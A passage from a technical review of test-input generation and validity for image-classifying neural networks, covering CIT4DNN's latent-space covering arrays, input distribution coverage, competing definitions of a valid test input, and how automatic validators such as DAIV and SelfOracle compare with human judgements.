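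The example divides each dimension into four intervals, with boundaries at −0.67, 0 and 0.67, so the plane has 16 rectangles. The four in the centre extend at most 0.95 from the origin, so they cannot contain a point in the shell. CIT4DNN leaves them out and covers every interval of both dimensions in six rows. The paper says that six are required, but four would be enough if the two inner intervals of each dimension were paired with different outer intervals of the other. The algorithm adds rows greedily and does not guarantee the shortest array.

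One row combines the interval from −0.67 to 0 with the interval above 0.67. A random point from these intervals will usually be too close to the origin, so the solver replaces it with one such as (−0.3, 3.0). This point is inside the shell, at a distance of √(0.09 + 9) ≈ 3.01 from the origin. Swapping the columns gives another test, (3.0, −0.3).

If the first coordinate is slant and the second is thickness, the point (−0.3, 3.0) is a very thick zero with an almost average slant. The point (2.1, 2.1), at a distance of 2.97, is about as rare but is both thick and slanted. With 20 intervals and 2-way coverage, at least one test would be a thick, slanted zero with both features in their top 5%.

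### The inner shell

Because the tails are equal, each band also excludes samples near the origin. The 99% band starts at a distance of 0.100 and the 97% band at 0.174, so a second shell between these radii also holds 1% of samples. CIT4DNN builds a separate covering array for this second shell and generates tests from both shells.

The paper defines the range of distances as the smallest one that contains the target share of samples, but the radii in its example are those of an equal-tailed interval. The smallest range containing 99% of samples would run from about 0.03 to 3.05, and the smallest containing 97% from about 0.07 to 2.68. Between these ranges, the outer shell would hold about 1.8% of samples and the inner shell about 0.2%. Equal tails therefore give the area around the origin more weight than the written definition does.

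Calling the inner shell rare is questionable, because any region holds little probability if it is small enough. The inner shell holds only 1% of samples, but so does the ring between distances of 1.000 and 1.017, and nobody would call a sample in that ring rare. The outer shell also holds 1%, but it has more than 100 times the area, so its density is much lower. The outer shell is therefore rare by density, while the inner shell is the most ordinary part of the space. The inner shell is unusual too if judged by typicality, which compares an input's density with that of normal samples.

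A digit that is average in all nine latent dimensions is rare but probably would not look strange. Because the VAE encodes all ten digits in one space, the centre of that space may instead produce a shape between several digits. In either case, a tester would learn little about thick, slanted zeros from a failure there.

Dola and colleagues do not report separate results for the two shells. In the rarest region they tested on MNIST, about 1,100 combinations of any three dimensions fit in the inner shell, compared with 8,000 in the outer one, so most of the tests probably come from the outer shell.

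### Input distribution coverage

CIT4DNN grew out of IDC, which measures how many combinations an existing test set covers (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023, *Input Distribution Coverage*). *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) combines the two in one framework, using IDC to evaluate test sets and CIT4DNN to generate them.

IDC first removes images that an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector rejects. It encodes the others as latent vectors, discards any vector outside the chosen shell and notes which interval each coordinate falls in. It then calculates

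IDC = t-way combinations in the test set / t-way combinations possible in the shell

One example uses dSprites, a set of small pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts that vary in position, size and rotation. The VAE has five useful dimensions with four intervals each, so there are 20 intervals to cover. The detector rejects one of the four test images, which is completely black. The other three cover 11 intervals, so the 1-way coverage is 55%. Two more images, generated for the missing intervals, raise it to 100%.

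The detector is necessary because a VAE's encoder produces a latent vector for any picture, including static. Without the detector, a tester could raise the score with meaningless images, as happens with neuron coverage. The detector takes over 99% of the running time, and its mistakes carry over into IDC. Three different detectors accepted between 1,628 and 1,845 images out of 2,000.

CIT4DNN has no such filter. Its 100% coverage refers to the latent vectors before decoding, and some of the decoded images might not pass IDC's check.

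Adding variety to a test set generally raises IDC more than adding more tests of the same kind. On dSprites, adding about 12,300 images of a new size raised the median coverage from 60.6% to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 images of the sizes already present raised it only to 63.2%. New variety raised coverage more in 585 of 750 such comparisons. The exception was rotation, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

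The measure also shows what an ordinary test set misses. The 10,000 MNIST test images covered 59% of the 3-way combinations. The left-leaning digits alone covered 36%, and the right-leaning digits alone covered 33%.

The evidence that higher IDC means finding more faults is weaker. Dola and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 to 1 between the two, but they built each test set by adding images to the previous one. Adding images can't lower coverage or the number of errors, so almost any measure that grows with the test set would have correlated strongly with faults.

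### Comparisons with SINVAD and random sampling

Dola and colleagues compared CIT4DNN with SINVAD, the evolutionary latent search, on MNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN. They defined the rare region as the part of the latent space outside the middle 99% of distances but inside the middle 99.99%. SINVAD ran for five hours per dataset on a graphics processor, while CIT4DNN finished in under 15 minutes without one. CIT4DNN achieved 107 times SINVAD's coverage and found 111 times as many faults.

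However, SINVAD searches for inputs near a decision boundary and does not favour this rare region. The results are closer on common inputs, where SINVAD found 842 faults on MNIST and CIT4DNN found 671. A second set of tests with shuffled columns brought CIT4DNN's total to 1,339, and generating both sets took only 50 seconds.

The paper also reports that CIT4DNN needs six orders of magnitude fewer inputs than random sampling, but its detailed results show a difference of four to five. The comparison covered the rare region between the middle 99.99% and the middle 99.9999% of the distribution, where only about one random sample in 10,000 falls. For MNIST, CIT4DNN needed 16,100 tests, while random sampling drew 1.5 billion vectors in an hour and reached only 88% coverage. Random sampling used about 18,000 times as many inputs as CIT4DNN on SVHN, the smallest difference, and 110,000 times as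 many on TaxiNet, the largest. TaxiNet is a set of runway pictures used to steer taxiing aircraft.

Most of this advantage comes from comparing CIT4DNN with an inefficient method of random sampling. In a standard normal distribution, a sample's direction is independent of its distance from the origin. A program could therefore choose a random direction and then a distance inside the shell, so that every sample would fall there. Of the 1.5 billion vectors for MNIST, only about 158,000 were in the shell, and these produced the 88% coverage. CIT4DNN covered every combination with a tenth as many tests. On SVHN, 53,900 random vectors in the shell reached 97% coverage, while CIT4DNN reached full coverage with 29,700 tests. The covering array therefore saves a useful number of tests, but the reduction is far less than a factor of 100,000.

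### Do latent dimensions match real features?

Three-way coverage guarantees combinations of latent intervals. These correspond to combinations of features such as slant and thickness only if the VAE encodes each feature in its own dimension.

This seems to work well on dSprites. When Dola and colleagues varied one dimension at a time, each of the five useful ones appeared to control a single property, such as size or horizontal position. But dSprites was designed around five independent features, and most datasets are messier. Dola and colleagues accept that a dimension may mix several features and that a feature may be spread over several dimensions. They could recognise slant in MNIST's latent space but found no recognisable features in FashionMNIST's.

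The standard normal distribution is unchanged by rotation, so it also doesn't determine which direction a feature lies along. Slant, for example, might lie along a diagonal between two dimensions. Covering the intervals of both dimensions would still produce digits with many different slants, but not necessarily every slant with every thickness.

There is some evidence that the tests still vary in visible ways. Dola and colleagues compared CIT4DNN with DeepHyperion-CS, a later version of DeepHyperion that explores features named by people. They sorted MNIST digits from both generators into grids, using pairs of three such features, including brightness and orientation. CIT4DNN took less than two minutes to generate a mixture of common and rare tests, which filled more cells than the tests DeepHyperion-CS generated in an hour. Rare tests alone also filled more cells than common ones. Nobody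 checked that the digits in those cells were readable, so some of the extra variety may be useless.

### Does latent rarity match rarity in the world?

A point far from the origin is rare under the distribution that the VAE is supposed to match, but the match is only approximate. In one FashionMNIST model, a dimension that IDC counts as useful had no test images in nine of its 20 intervals, though those nine should have held 45% of the data. Moving a long way along such a dimension may barely change the image, so a vector that counts as rare could produce an ordinary image.

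The decoder also has few training examples in the rarest regions. The region with about one sample in 10,000 should contain only about six of MNIST's 60,000 training images, so the images decoded there are largely extrapolated from more common digits. Dola and colleagues checked whether the images were realistic, using quality scores and inspection by eye, but only for the common 99% of the latent space. They expect that going too far out will produce images unlike the training data, and leave finding the limit to future work. Guo and colleagues likewise note that keeping inputs meaningful is often difficult with methods of this kind.

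Even a perfect VAE would measure only how rare an input is in its training data. The Udacity driving dataset, which Dola and colleagues used, comes from a simulator, so an image that is rare in the dataset may be common on real roads. Testers who know how often certain conditions occur in real use would have to add that information themselves.

### Do rare inputs reveal more faults?

Dola and colleagues trained two networks for each dataset and counted a fault whenever they disagreed. On the driving and runway pictures, the networks disagreed if their steering or heading outputs were in opposite directions by a large enough margin. The table shows the share of tests that produced a fault in each of three regions of the latent space. The first contains the middle 99% of distances, the second the next 0.99% and the third the 0.0099% beyond that.

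| Dataset | Common (99%) | Rare (0.99%) | Very rare (0.0099%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2% | 11.3% | 19.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 24.4% | 25.6% | 27.0% |
| SVHN | 18.6% | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| TaxiNet | 12.9% | 16.3% | 17.0% |
| Udacity | 6.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |

The share nearly quadrupled on MNIST, rose modestly on three other datasets and did not change on Udacity. Dola and colleagues suggest that Udacity may be an exception because its number of tests did not grow with rarity. But the number hardly grew on SVHN either, and faults there still increased by 32%. The generator may also be a cause, since only 27% of the real Udacity test images had a similar image among those from the VAE, compared with 75% for MNIST. The tests may therefore have missed much of what can happen in the simulator.

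If rare vectors more often produce images with no single correct answer, the networks will disagree more even if they are no worse at reading clear but unusual digits. There is reason for caution because disagreement was high even on common generated images. The two networks had error rates of 0.95% and 1.47% on held-out MNIST images, so they could disagree on at most 2.4% of them, but they disagreed on 5.2% of the common generated images. On FashionMNIST, the limit was about 14% and they disagreed on 24.4%. The covering array may include more difficult combinations than a random sample would, or the decoder may produce less distinct images than a camera or scanner. People would have to label the failures to find out which.

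In *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025) object in one sentence that CIT4DNN does not target a network's weaknesses and that rare inputs "may not expose vulnerabilities". Dwyer is also a co-author of CIT4DNN. They do not test this objection, because they compare their own generator only with tools that alter pixels. The MNIST results count against the objection, and the Udacity results support it.

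The later paper on LATTE compares it directly with CIT4DNN. Duan and colleagues argue that spreading tests over many combinations leaves fewer tests in regions where the classifier is uncertain. LATTE found more disagreements than CIT4DNN on MNIST. It also found 4,726 per 10,000 images on FashionMNIST, compared with CIT4DNN's 2,696, and 4,991 on SVHN, compared with 2,463.

The paper does not state how rare CIT4DNN's inputs were. CIT4DNN's disagreement rates on FashionMNIST and SVHN match those in the very rare column above, but its rate on MNIST was 7.2%, far below the column's 19.6%. At 19.6%, it would have found about 1,960 disagreements, still fewer than LATTE's 2,756.

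LATTE is probably better for finding many disagreements quickly. But it moves every image towards another class, which makes some images ambiguous, and it does not record which combinations of features it has tried. For testing whether a classifier can recognise thick, slanted zeros, a few readable examples from that part of the latent space are more useful than thousands of disagreements elsewhere.

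## What makes a new input valid

A network is at fault only when it gives a wrong answer to a valid input, so testers have to decide which inputs are valid. Some researchers compare an input with the training data, some ask people whether they can label it, and others check it against a written description of what the system must do. These methods often give different results for unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones needed to test generalisation.

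### Inputs that follow the training distribution

For Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, a valid input is one that follows the training distribution. They train a generative model on the classifier's training data, use it to estimate how probable a test input is, and accept the input if

p(x) ≥ α

where p(x) is the estimate and α is a threshold. A low estimate suggests that the classifier had few training examples like x, and nobody can guarantee its accuracy on such inputs.

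Dola, Dwyer and Soffa also want to save developers' time. Someone has to examine every failed test, and developers who keep finding meaningless images may stop using the test generator. They therefore build the check into the search by adding λp(x), where λ is a constant, to the objective that DeepXplore maximises, so the search favours images that resemble the training data. On MNIST, this produced more than five times as many valid images as running DeepXplore and filtering its output.

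### Inputs that people can label

Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one "to which a human can confidently assign a label" from the task's classes. This definition does not depend on the training data, so a typed 7 is valid for a digit classifier even if every training image was handwritten. A photograph of a car is invalid for an animal classifier.

The definition refers to experts in the task, but Riccio and Tonella recruited ordinary crowd workers, which is reasonable for digits and pizzas. For each digit image, the workers could choose one of the ten digits or say that it was not a digit. They could not answer "5 or 6", so anyone unsure had to guess or reject the image. A chosen label therefore does not prove that the worker was as confident as the definition requires.

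### Inputs that a requirement covers

Developers of aircraft and medical devices have to trace their tests back to written requirements. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, bring this practice to neural networks. Each of their requirements has the form "if P, then the network shall Q". An input x is a valid test of the requirement if P(x) is true, and the network N fails the test if Q(N(x)) is false. They wrote 23 requirements for four datasets, including these:

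| Dataset | If the picture shows | the network shall |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | a very thick 3 | answer "3" |
| Celebrity faces | a person wearing eyeglasses and a hat | detect the eyeglasses |
| Simulated driving | a vehicle within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane | not accelerate |
| ImageNet | a single real animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs | name some kind of bird |

The digit requirements combine features that seldom occur together in the dataset, so a tester could easily add one for thick, slanted zeros.

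These requirements are deliberately weaker than full correctness. The driving example comes from a Virginia law against following too closely. Ten metres is closer than the law allows, so a network that accelerates at that distance from the car ahead is certainly at fault. But the test passes a network that keeps a steady speed five metres behind another car, even though the car may be breaking the law.

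To generate tests, Mozumder and colleagues tag each training image with terms such as "very thick" or "within 10 metres". They fine-tune Flux, a model that generates pictures from written prompts, on the images that match a requirement's condition. They then prompt Flux with that condition and check the network's answers on the generated images. Across 19 requirements, 91.9% of the generated images matched their conditions, as measured by classifiers trained to recognise the terms.

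Safety regulators use a broader version of the same idea, called an operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as types of road, weather and speed. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025) explains that, under guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), developers define one for each AI component and use it to manage the component's data. According to Stefani (2026), they must also show that they have verified the component across all relevant operating conditions. The data have to match the operating conditions, so a condition missing from the training data is a gap in the data.

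### Five inputs under the three definitions

The table applies the definitions to five unfamiliar inputs.

| Input | Follows the training distribution? | Can people label it? | Do the requirements or operating conditions cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white house number | No, if the training photographs are in colour | Yes, if it is legible | Only if the system will receive such pictures |
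| Shape halfway between a 5 and a 6 | Possibly | No | Yes, if the requirement allows for doubt |
| Cat photograph with a heavy filter | Depends on the training photographs | Yes, while the cat is recognisable | Yes for a photo app, no for a wildlife camera |
| Tumour scan from a new machine | Probably not | Yes, if a radiologist can read it | Only if the list of machines includes it |
| Overturned lorry on a motorway | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if the car may drive itself there |

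In Riccio and Tonella's study, DeepJanus redraws house-number digits from the SVHN dataset in pure black and white. Two automatic validators accepted at most one of its 100 pictures, although people accepted 61% of those on which they agreed. The validators correctly detected that the pictures differ from the training data, but whether this matters depends on the product. A system that reads only a mapping company's colour photographs may never receive such a picture, but one that also reads scanned building plans will.

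People sometimes write a shape halfway between a 5 and a 6, so it can follow the training distribution. It fails Riccio and Tonella's definition because nobody can label it with confidence. Testers can still use it, because Mozumder and colleagues let a requirement permit several answers. For example, a tester could require the network to answer "5" or "6" and count "1" as a failure.

Whether the filtered cat is a valid input depends on the wording of the requirement. Mozumder and colleagues included the word "real" in their bird requirement to exclude paintings. A tester who wrote a similar requirement for cats would have to decide whether a photograph filtered to look like a painting still shows a real cat.

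A scan from a new machine may have unfamiliar contrast or noise and still be easy for a radiologist to read. Applying Riccio and Tonella's definition to such scans would be expensive because crowd workers could not judge them. The definition also excludes some scans whose correct label is known but could not be assigned from the picture, such as a scan of a tumour that a biopsy confirmed but no radiologist could see. If validity is instead defined by a list of approved machines, a scan from the new machine becomes valid when the hospital adds that machine to the list, even though neither the scan nor the network has changed.

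If no training picture contains an overturned lorry, a validator based on the training distribution may reject a picture of one, but a driver would know to brake. UN News (2026) reports that new international rules require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, the car must meet this standard within its operational design domain by preventing accidents that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Lorries do overturn on motorways, so a manufacturer could hardly call the event unforeseeable. The rules are not yet fully in force. In July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave countries in its system of shared vehicle approvals six months to object to the version that would apply to them.

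### Validity and realism

Riccio and Tonella distinguish validity from realism. A photograph of a dog edited to look extremely unrealistic is still a valid input for an animal classifier if people can recognise an animal in it. An ordinary photograph of a car is realistic but invalid for the same classifier.

Guo and colleagues combine the two, requiring valid inputs to be recognisable and to stay natural after a generator alters them. Under this stricter rule, the cat with the heavy filter may be invalid even though it is still recognisable as a cat.

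"Realistic" also has more than one meaning. Mozumder and colleagues want generated images to be realistic in comparison with the training data. Speth, Jasper and colleagues define realistic test cases in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* as those that lie in the distribution of real-world data. A photograph of an overturned lorry is realistic in this second sense, but it may score badly in a comparison with training pictures that show only upright vehicles.

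Mozumder and colleagues had a similar result when they prompted Flux for driving pictures without fine-tuning it first. They say the results differed from the training pictures, for example by showing cars driving in the opposite direction, and treat this as a reason to fine-tune the model. But oncoming traffic is common on real roads, so some of those pictures might have been useful tests.

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) makes a stronger claim for realism, that a test's relevance is proportional to how likely its scenario is in the real world. Frequency matters when developers decide what to fix first, but so does the harm a failure would cause. If an overturned lorry is a thousand times rarer than a dirty lens, but misreading it is ten thousand times as harmful, the lorry accounts for ten times as much expected harm at the same failure rate.

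That paper estimates naturalness with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. A generated image that looks like its seed gets a good score, but a natural photograph of a zebra in snow would get a poor score if the seed showed a zebra on grass. The measure therefore penalises large changes even when they are realistic.

A network that misclassifies the filtered cat image is wrong, no matter how artificial the image looks. The image's realism can help us judge how much the mistake matters.

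### The argument for discarding OOD failures

If a valid input has to follow the training distribution, a failure on an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is not a valid test result. Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, uses this idea to filter generated tests. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers build a network to handle only inputs from its training distribution.
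2. A failure on an OOD input is therefore not a defect in the network.
3. Tests should report only defects, so testers should discard OOD failures.

Berend bases the claim about what networks are built for on a basic assumption of deep learning, that the training data follow a distribution that matches the task. This is a fair account of what training can guarantee, but users care about the task, and its match with the training data is only assumed. For example, a hospital wants a network that finds tumours, including in scans from next year's machine. Sun (2019) ties a system's specification to the data expected when it makes predictions, which may differ from the data developers collected for training.

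Whether an OOD failure is a defect depends partly on whether one is judging the training algorithm or the developers who chose its data. Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Cats are not fish*, distinguish errors caused by poor model quality from errors on outliers that the model cannot handle because it lacked training data. If a self-driving car fails on overturned lorries because its developers left them out of the training data, the car has a defect that they can fix by collecting more data, even if the training algorithm did as well as it could with the examples it had. The case for not calling a failure a defect is much stronger when the input has no right answer, such as a letter K shown to a digit classifier.

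The recommendation to discard OOD failures also assumes that these failures will do no harm when the system is in use. This might be true if the finished system rejects OOD inputs. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa sketch a system that runs an OOD detector first and calls the network only if the detector accepts the input. They propose testing the network on inputs from its distribution and the detector on a wider range. A picture of an overturned lorry would then test the detector, which would fail if it accepted the picture.

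But if the finished system has no detector, its users will still encounter the failures that the testers filtered out. Even with a detector, someone has to decide what the system should do when the detector rejects an input. A rejected image of a digit can be sent to a person to read, but a car on a motorway has to do something immediately.

Finally, the filter has to identify OOD inputs correctly. Berend acknowledges that no perfect ground truth exists for this. In the study by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, one generative model flagged fewer than 1% of DLFuzz's images for one MNIST classifier as invalid, while another flagged all of DLFuzz's MNIST images.

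### Berend's evidence

Berend tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. A generator altered training images with rotations, colour changes and similar operations, kept those that raised coverage, and recorded the network's errors. Berend then added an OOD detector to the coverage measure and counted an image as OOD if its detector score exceeded the 99th percentile of the training data's scores.

The table shows how much the number of tests fell after this change. The finer coverage measure divides each neuron's output range into sections.

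| Dataset | Coverage measure | Fall in correctly classified tests | Fall in misclassified tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neuron coverage | 61.81% | 55.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | Finer measure | 0.55% | 9.76% |
| MNIST | Neuron coverage | 79.18% | 12.77% |
| MNIST | Finer measure | −0.26% | 7.72% |

Berend emphasises that the filter removed 55.44% of the CIFAR-10 errors, reducing them from 24,646 to 10,983. This is by far the largest of the four reductions in errors. In the same experiment, the filter removed an even larger share of the correctly classified tests, and on MNIST it removed 79% of the correctly classified tests but only 13% of the errors. The networks evidently classified many of the supposedly irrelevant images correctly, which makes it harder to excuse their errors on others by saying that such images are beyond what they should be expected to handle.

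Berend's description of these percentages as the share of tests that the detector declared OOD cannot be quite right, because one of them is negative. With the finer measure on MNIST, the number of correctly classified tests rose from 16,370 to 16,413. The detector probably also changed which images the generator kept as new seeds, so the "before" and "after" figures seem to come from different searches.

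The threshold also affects what the results mean. By definition, about 1% of the training images lie above the 99th percentile, or about 600 of MNIST's 60,000. If the detector's scores reflect rarity, these may include the thick, slanted zeros. A filter that flags 1% of the training images and more than half of the altered errors has detected a difference, but that difference may be an unusual colour or angle that leaves the object easy to recognise. Berend does not report asking people to check.

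Berend also retrained the networks, adding 10,000 errors to the original training set each time. Networks retrained on in-distribution errors were 10.05% more accurate than networks retrained on randomly selected errors. When Berend added only out-of-distribution errors, accuracy fell by 54.62% on average.

These accuracies were measured on 2,000 other generated errors, so they do not show how the retrained networks performed on ordinary images or on naturally unfamiliar ones. The original network presumably misclassified all 2,000, so its accuracy on them would be zero. The 54.62% fall must then be relative to another retrained network, probably the one that used random errors. Berend does not state how many of the 2,000 errors were in distribution. If most were, retraining on in-distribution errors had an advantage because the training and test errors were alike.

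The earlier study by Berend, Xie and colleagues is much larger, with 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs. It found that taking the distribution into account improved retraining by up to 21.5%. This is reasonable support for using the distribution to select retraining data, at least for repairing errors on generated inputs. But an image can be poor training material and still be a good test. Training on a thousand strangely coloured cats might make a classifier worse at recognising ordinary ones, but it would still be a mistake for the classifier not to recognise the strange ones.

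### What filtering removes

The main objection to filtering is that it removes the unseen scenarios that testers are looking for. If a dataset has no overturned lorries, a generator might still produce a suitable picture of one, but a filter based on the same dataset would probably reject it.

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) reports that recent studies count an input as invalid if the training set contains too few similar examples. Taken literally, this rule makes every thick, slanted zero invalid, although MNIST contains a few and people can read them.

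Supporters of filtering can reply that a rare input is still inside the distribution, and that a well-chosen threshold would keep it. CIT4DNN follows this approach by searching for rare combinations within the distribution its generative model has learned. This resolves the conflict for thick, slanted zeros, but not for typed digits or digits from new scanners, because these come from a different source.

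Ahmed and Courville suggest a narrower filter. They argue that the out-of-distribution inputs of practical interest are those that differ in meaning within a specified context. For a digit classifier, this filter would remove the letter K and keep the typed 7, and it would still spare developers from examining most of the meaningless pictures that worry Dola, Dwyer and Soffa. But a detector trained on images alone cannot directly tell which differences change the meaning, so someone has to supply that information.

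### Definitions that keep unfamiliar inputs

Riccio and Tonella's definition avoids the conflict because it does not refer to the training data. A digit can be as unfamiliar as the tester likes, as long as people can read it. The main drawback is the human labour that the definition requires. Riccio and Tonella needed 220 people to check 1,080 images, with two people per image. Tasks such as reading scans would need experts. An image can also be valid even if the system will never receive it, such as a digit made of seashells for a cheque reader, so testers still have to decide which failures matter.

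Requirements and operating conditions also avoid the conflict, provided that they are based on knowledge of the task and not copied from the dataset. They can include the new scanner before anyone has collected scans from it. But regulators give developers so little guidance on writing them that Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, had to devise a format for describing operating conditions. Stefani adds that such a description is often a mere list, and that there is a large gap between writing the list and showing that tests cover it. The people who write the list may also forget overturned lorries, just as the people who collected the data did. A company could also remove conditions in which its system fails, which is legitimate if the system is never used in those conditions.

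Requirements can also be wrong. One of Mozumder and colleagues' rules was that a car must slow down if a red or yellow light controls its lane. The network failed this test very often, but the lights in the failing pictures were far down the road. Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding "within 25 metres" to the rule. The failures showed that the rule was badly written, but not necessarily that the network drives badly.

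Another rule required the car to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. Mozumder and colleagues inspected 30 failures, and all of them showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network had been right not to accelerate. The paper reports false positive rates below 11.5% of all tests, but the rate was 100% of the failures inspected for this rule. They fixed the problem by removing pictures with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead from the data used to fine-tune Flux. Only one of the next 1,000 tests failed, and it was also a false alarm. However, the new tests probably include few scenes with a car 20 metres ahead, which the rule also covers.

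Their generator therefore brings back some of the dependence on training data that the requirements avoid. The rule against accelerating towards a vehicle covers an overturned lorry. But the generator learns to draw vehicles from 10,885 pictures of one simulated town, so it is unlikely to draw an overturned lorry unless those pictures include one. Testing that case would require a simulator, photographs from elsewhere or a generative model with broader training.

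Testers who define validity by requirements or human labels can still use OOD scores. They can keep every valid failure and record its score. A high score suggests that the developers need to collect new kinds of data, while a low score suggests a problem with inputs the network should already handle. Berend proposes studying the causes of in-distribution and OOD errors separately to guide repairs, which requires testers to keep both kinds of error.

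## Automatic validity checks compared with human judgement

Having people check every generated image is slow and expensive, so testers often use a validator, a program that classifies images as valid or invalid. Most validators measure how closely an image resembles the training data, while testers usually want to know whether a person could label it. When researchers gave the same images to validators and people, the results often differed.

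### DAIV

DAIV (distribution-aware input validation) is the validator that Dola and colleagues used in 2021 to check the output of several test generators. It relies on a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the same images as the classifier. The VAE rebuilds familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones. For each pixel i, the decoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ instead of a single brightness. DAIV then calculates how probable the image's actual brightness values xᵢ are. If the pixels follow independent normal distributions, the logarithm of this reconstruction probability is

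log p = −Σ [(xᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) + log σᵢ] + constant

A pixel that differs from its predicted mean lowers the score, especially where σᵢ is small because the decoder expected little variation.

To decide which scores are too low, DAIV needs a second dataset of images known to be invalid:

1. The tester chooses outsiders that have the same image size as the training data but show different things. Dola and colleagues used FashionMNIST clothing for MNIST, and CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles for SVHN house numbers.
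2. DAIV scores the held-out images from both datasets.
3. It tries many thresholds and calculates the F-measure of each, F = 2PR / (P + R). P is the share of rejected images that are outsiders, and R is the share of outsiders that it rejects.
4. It keeps the threshold with the highest F-measure and rejects any generated image that scores lower.

On MNIST, the resulting threshold rejected 0.3% of the real digits and accepted 1.42% of the clothing images. On SVHN, it rejected 2.4% of the real house numbers and accepted 6.19% of the out-of-distribution images.

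These error rates are low, but they measure how well DAIV separates digits from clothes. A generated test is more likely to be a damaged or unusual digit than a picture of clothing. If clothes score far below digits, many thresholds in the gap will separate the two datasets almost equally well, but only some of them would accept a noisy 5.

### SelfOracle

SelfOracle, which its developers first built for self-driving cars, needs no outsiders. Its VAE rebuilds each image with a single value per pixel, and SelfOracle measures the reconstruction error, the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. Riccio and Tonella describe how it sets a threshold:

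1. It records the reconstruction error of every training image.
2. It fits a Gamma distribution to these errors. This is a family of curves for positive quantities, with a long tail of large values.
3. The tester chooses a false-alarm rate α, the share of ordinary images that the validator may reject.
4. SelfOracle finds the threshold τ for which Pr(error > τ) = α under the fitted curve, and rejects images whose error exceeds τ.

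If the fitted curve has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, a false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 50, and 0.01% puts it at about 80. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%, which corresponds to six of MNIST's 60,000 training images. With so few images that far out, the threshold depends heavily on whether the Gamma curve fits the extreme tail.

The false-alarm rate limits how many ordinary images SelfOracle loses. It puts no limit on how many unreadable images get through.

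### How many tests DAIV rejected

Dola and colleagues applied DAIV to tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. DeepConcolic combines ordinary runs of a network with symbolic reasoning about which inputs would activate more of its neurons. They tested four MNIST classifiers and four SVHN classifiers. On average, DAIV rejected 42% of the tests.

The rejection rate varied widely. On MNIST, DAIV rejected more than 90% of the images that DeepXplore had partly covered with a rectangle, but fewer than 1% of those with small dark squares. When DeepXplore changed the lighting, the rejection rate was 94% for one classifier, 63% for another and below 1% for the remaining two. DAIV rejected every test from DeepConcolic.

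The rejected tests could also make a test set look more thorough. In a 52-neuron MNIST classifier, adding 100 invalid DeepXplore tests raised neuron coverage from 0.692 to 0.808. Another 100 valid tests might also have raised it, so the increase does not show that invalid tests activate neurons especially well. Adding the invalid DLFuzz tests did not raise coverage above the 0.462 that the valid ones had reached.

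Across all classifiers, generators and four coverage measures, invalid tests achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. This figure is skewed towards the invalid tests because a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests. Even so, testers clearly cannot use coverage to judge whether the images are valid.

Adding the VAE's score to DeepXplore's objective produced more than five times as many valid tests on MNIST but only 1.6 times as many on SVHN. For the smallest MNIST classifier, the number of valid tests rose from 1 to 29. The average time needed to produce a valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

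However, the same VAE guided the search and checked the results. A search that maximises a score can find images that score well but are unreadable, and no people assessed the images.

PixelCNN++, the second generative model in the study, predicts each pixel from the ones before it, which lets it calculate a density directly. It separated digits from clothes even better than the VAE, rejecting 0.14% of the digits and accepting 0.56% of the clothes. Yet it rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST images, most of which the VAE had accepted. On SVHN, PixelCNN++ rejected over 60% of DLFuzz's images, while the VAE rejected 9% to 20%. A validator's accuracy on clearly out-of-distribution images therefore does little to predict how it will treat a digit with faint noise.

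### The comparison with 220 people

Riccio and Tonella compared the validity judgements of DAIV and SelfOracle with those of people. They ran five generators until each had produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet. DeepJanus cannot handle ImageNet, so only the other four produced images for it. Every image was supposed to show a 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza. Two of the study's 220 crowd workers judged each image.

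The table shows the share of images that each validator and the human workers classified as valid. The human figures exclude images on which the two workers disagreed about validity. The last column gives the share of valid images that still belonged to the seed's class.

| Dataset | Generator | DAIV | SelfOracle | People | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
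| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
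| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

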